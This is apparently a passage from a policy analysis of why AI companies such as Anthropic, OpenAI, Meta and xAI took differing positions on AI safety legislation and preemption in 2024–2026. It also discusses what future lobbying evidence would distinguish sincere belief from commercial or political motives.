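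Meta's record also weakens some of the best evidence that Anthropic's warnings are sincere, which is the delay of its Mythos models. Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse agent, an AI assistant that acts for its user, for several months to make it safe and secure. He added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." If a company that warns so little will also delay a product for months, ordinary concerns about security and reputation may explain more of these delays than they seemed to. Anthropic's case differs because it gave up part of its lead, but Meta's delay is still a reason to think more companies would make such a sacrifice without fearing a catastrophe.

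### Anthropic and OpenAI split in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI were as similar in 2025 as any two of the six companies. Both warned of catastrophe, sold access to closed models, needed huge sums from investors and had legal structures meant to protect their missions. Yet Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed preemption, while OpenAI did the reverse.

A cause that affects both companies equally can't explain why they disagreed. This counts against investor pressure as a complete explanation. It also counts against competition, since both companies were in the same race and SB 53 covered both, and against the case for waiting, since both could see much the same evidence about AI capabilities. Shared pressures left the companies room to choose differently, but may still have kept both from asking for more. Neither asked for a blocking power in 2025, and the need for capital could be part of the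 reason.

Comparing the companies supports explanations that allow for differences between leaders. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their new company as the safer one, so the two groups probably disagreed well before 2025 about how to handle the danger. The comparison also supports political opportunism as an explanation. In the submission that Meyer describes, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary arrangement that would override state laws. The government could test new models, and companies would receive contracts and warnings about security threats. Anthropic's submission asked for strong testing roles for two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI Safety Institute, after the administration had dismissed many of their staff. Both companies accepted government testing, but OpenAI proposed it in a form that the White House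 was more likely to welcome.

The cost of complying with SB 53 is a weak explanation for OpenAI's opposition. Anthropic could easily support the bill because it was already doing most of what it required, but OpenAI had also published a safety framework and would not have had to change much either. OpenAI may have worried more about the precedent, since a mild law in California could lead to stricter ones elsewhere. This would also explain why it cared so much about preemption.

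Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic has always marketed itself as the careful company, and opposing a transparency law would have damaged that image. OpenAI had a broader public to please and less to gain from being known as the industry's strictest company. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could have come from sincere belief, commercial strategy or both. Its opposition to preemption is better evidence of belief, because it angered a government that was also a customer.

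### Musk supported SB 1047 while running a competitor

In August 2024, a year after he founded xAI, Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had argued for AI regulation for over 20 years, according to the Future of Life Institute. He compared AI to any other product that could endanger the public.

The bill would have applied to xAI as well as to OpenAI and Google. Musk's support for it is evidence against the view that competition or the need for capital forces every developer to oppose binding rules, because xAI faced the same competition and also needed investors' money. His support fits fairly well with the milder version of the competition argument, in which a company accepts rules that also bind its rivals, but OpenAI and Google could have supported the bill for the same reason. The case most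 strongly supports the explanation based on long-held beliefs about the danger, since Musk held his views on regulation before he founded xAI.

Rivalry is the alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss, although Musk could have expected at most a small advantage from the bill. In 2024 xAI was behind the companies that opposed it, and Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had helped to found. A law that slowed every developer might have given xAI time to catch up, but the bill did not limit the pace of development, and a young company would have had to build its compliance system from scratch.

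Musk's support also took little effort. He wrote a post on his own social network, and the Future of Life Institute found no other position by xAI on the laws it examined. A controlling owner can announce such a view without consulting investors, lawyers or a policy team, so the post is good evidence of what Musk thought that day but weaker evidence of what xAI would have lobbied for. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code, a choice consistent with the post because it separated rules about catastrophic risk from the code's other duties.

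Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk "had pointedly not joined" industry-wide calls for a slowdown before he wrote "Dario is right" in September 2026. He had, however, signed the open letter for a six-month pause in March 2023, before he announced xAI. He may have become less willing to slow down once he owned a competitor, though he may also have disliked the other people calling for it.

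### What the convergence of 2026 changes

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted mandatory federal rules. Their founders and legal structures were much the same as in 2025, so differences in these cannot explain why OpenAI changed its position. Something that changed during the year must have contributed, possibly the growing evidence of danger, OpenAI's own hacking incident or the shift in public mood. The contrast between the two companies in 2025 is therefore evidence about one year under a government hostile to regulation, and does not show that OpenAI will always oppose such laws.

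Berkowitz gives some support to the political explanation. He suggests that publicly putting safety before growth may have been the companies' only chance of avoiding a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay would be a costly signal if safety were the main reason, but OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, when the reported obstacle was its valuation.

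The two companies still disagreed on much. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to require outside evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would publish their findings and could look beyond the developer's own safety guidelines, but the state could not use the findings to halt development. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic called this "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred an Illinois law that requires a yearly audit of whether companies follow their own safety rules.

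Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He also argued that inconsistent laws would bring confusion instead of safety. OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. This is a serious objection, because delay can leave people exposed. It would be stronger if the bill made companies wait for a review before each release, but Ryan describes reviews at fixed intervals and no power to halt a model.

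The companies also still differed over blocking power and preemption. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not address whether the government should be able to stop a release. Anthropic still opposed preemption without an equally strong federal law, while OpenAI saw state laws as a bridge to a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic publicly asked for stricter rules than OpenAI in both 2025 and 2026, even though both companies changed their positions. The earlier conclusion therefore holds in part, because differences between the companies explain which one asked for more. Events they both experienced may explain why both asked for more than before.

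The ranking of the companies is less clear on outside evaluators. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's federal audit mandate, which requires licensed evaluators, a month before Anthropic's leaked draft proposed letting evaluators certify themselves. A ranking based on that clause alone in October would have put OpenAI first. Hashim notes that the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act when AI safety mattered much less politically, so he expected later bills to be stronger.

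OpenAI's support for federal audits also helps explain its resistance in Massachusetts. If the company disliked independent evaluation in general, it would have had little reason to back it in Congress. Its objection to a patchwork of state laws, which it has made since 2024, is consistent with both positions. But the complaint about delays that it made in Massachusetts would apply to a federal evaluation too, and OpenAI risks little by supporting a federal bill that Congress is unlikely to pass.

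### How little six companies can prove

Even a perfect match between a feature and a company's position may be a coincidence. Five of the six companies or their lobbyists had a known position on preemption in 2025, and only Anthropic opposed it. Suppose a researcher lists ten unrelated yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent at any company. Each feature has a 1 in 16 chance of separating Anthropic from the other four, so there is a 48 percent chance that at least one does. Anthropic does stand out in several ways. It warns most, has released no model weights and was founded by people who left a rival. Any or none of these differences could explain its position.

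Many features also occur together. Google, Microsoft and Meta have profits from older businesses, large lobbying operations and memberships in many trade associations. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such profits and were founded by people who already worried about AI. If the older companies resist a rule more than Anthropic does, the comparison can't show whether money, products or beliefs made the difference. A frontier developer with large outside profits and a deeply worried chief executive would help separate these explanations, but among the six, only xAI under SpaceX comes close, and its record is limited.

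The companies also watch each other, so their positions are not independent evidence. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Musk agreed an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Counting these as four independent decisions would exaggerate the agreement, because silence could have looked reckless once Amodei had spoken. Zuckerberg's dissent four days later was also a reply to his rivals, and it may have appealed to a president who had just called the danger a hoax.

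Evidence of private lobbying could reverse some of these conclusions. Anthropic's draft bill became public only because somebody leaked it, and it made the company look less strict than its published proposals had. Other companies may have similar drafts. Legislators and journalists have looked hardest at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the records of Microsoft and xAI may look simple only because so little of them is public.

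Critics and defenders worked out many of these explanations after seeing what the companies did, so an explanation's fit with the record of 2024 and 2025 is often weak evidence for it. Predictions about future events are a fairer test.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Massachusetts offers an early test. Its requirement for independent AI evaluations is part of an economic development bill, but the House passed its version without the requirement, by 148 votes to 2. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that six negotiators have been working on a compromise since the end of July. The bill dies unless both chambers pass the same text by 5 January 2027, so a company can defeat the requirement quietly by encouraging delay. If OpenAI now tells the negotiators that it can accept the evaluations, its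 change of position in September went beyond a preference for federal law. If it still resists them while supporting the same kind of evaluation in Congress, it probably objects to regulation by states. And if Anthropic praises the requirement in public but does nothing to get it passed, its support will look more like a way to gain goodwill.

A change in a company's market position would help show whether its stance on rules comes from belief or competitive advantage. Critics say that limiting how fast all companies develop AI suits Anthropic because it is ahead. If Anthropic fell behind and still asked for a limit, that criticism would be much weaker. Meta is the opposite case because it has caught up. Zuckerberg should now become more willing to accept a universal limit if competition explains his position, but not if he sincerely doesn't believe in the danger.

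A serious vote on the FRONTIER Act would test the explanations better than any of the published proposals. The bill binds all the large American developers, includes a blocking power and protects them from many conflicting state laws. A company that fears only being restrained alone should support it. A company that objects to the bill's design should name the clauses it wants changed and support the bill once Congress changes them. A company that does not mean its warnings should keep finding new objections.

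Researchers would learn the most from the amendments that companies request in private. If legislators published every draft and proposed change that a developer gave them, with its date, outsiders could compare them with the company's public proposals and with its rivals' requests. They could also see whether a company's requests changed after a funding round, an election or a safety incident. Legislators could start doing this without waiting for a new AI law.
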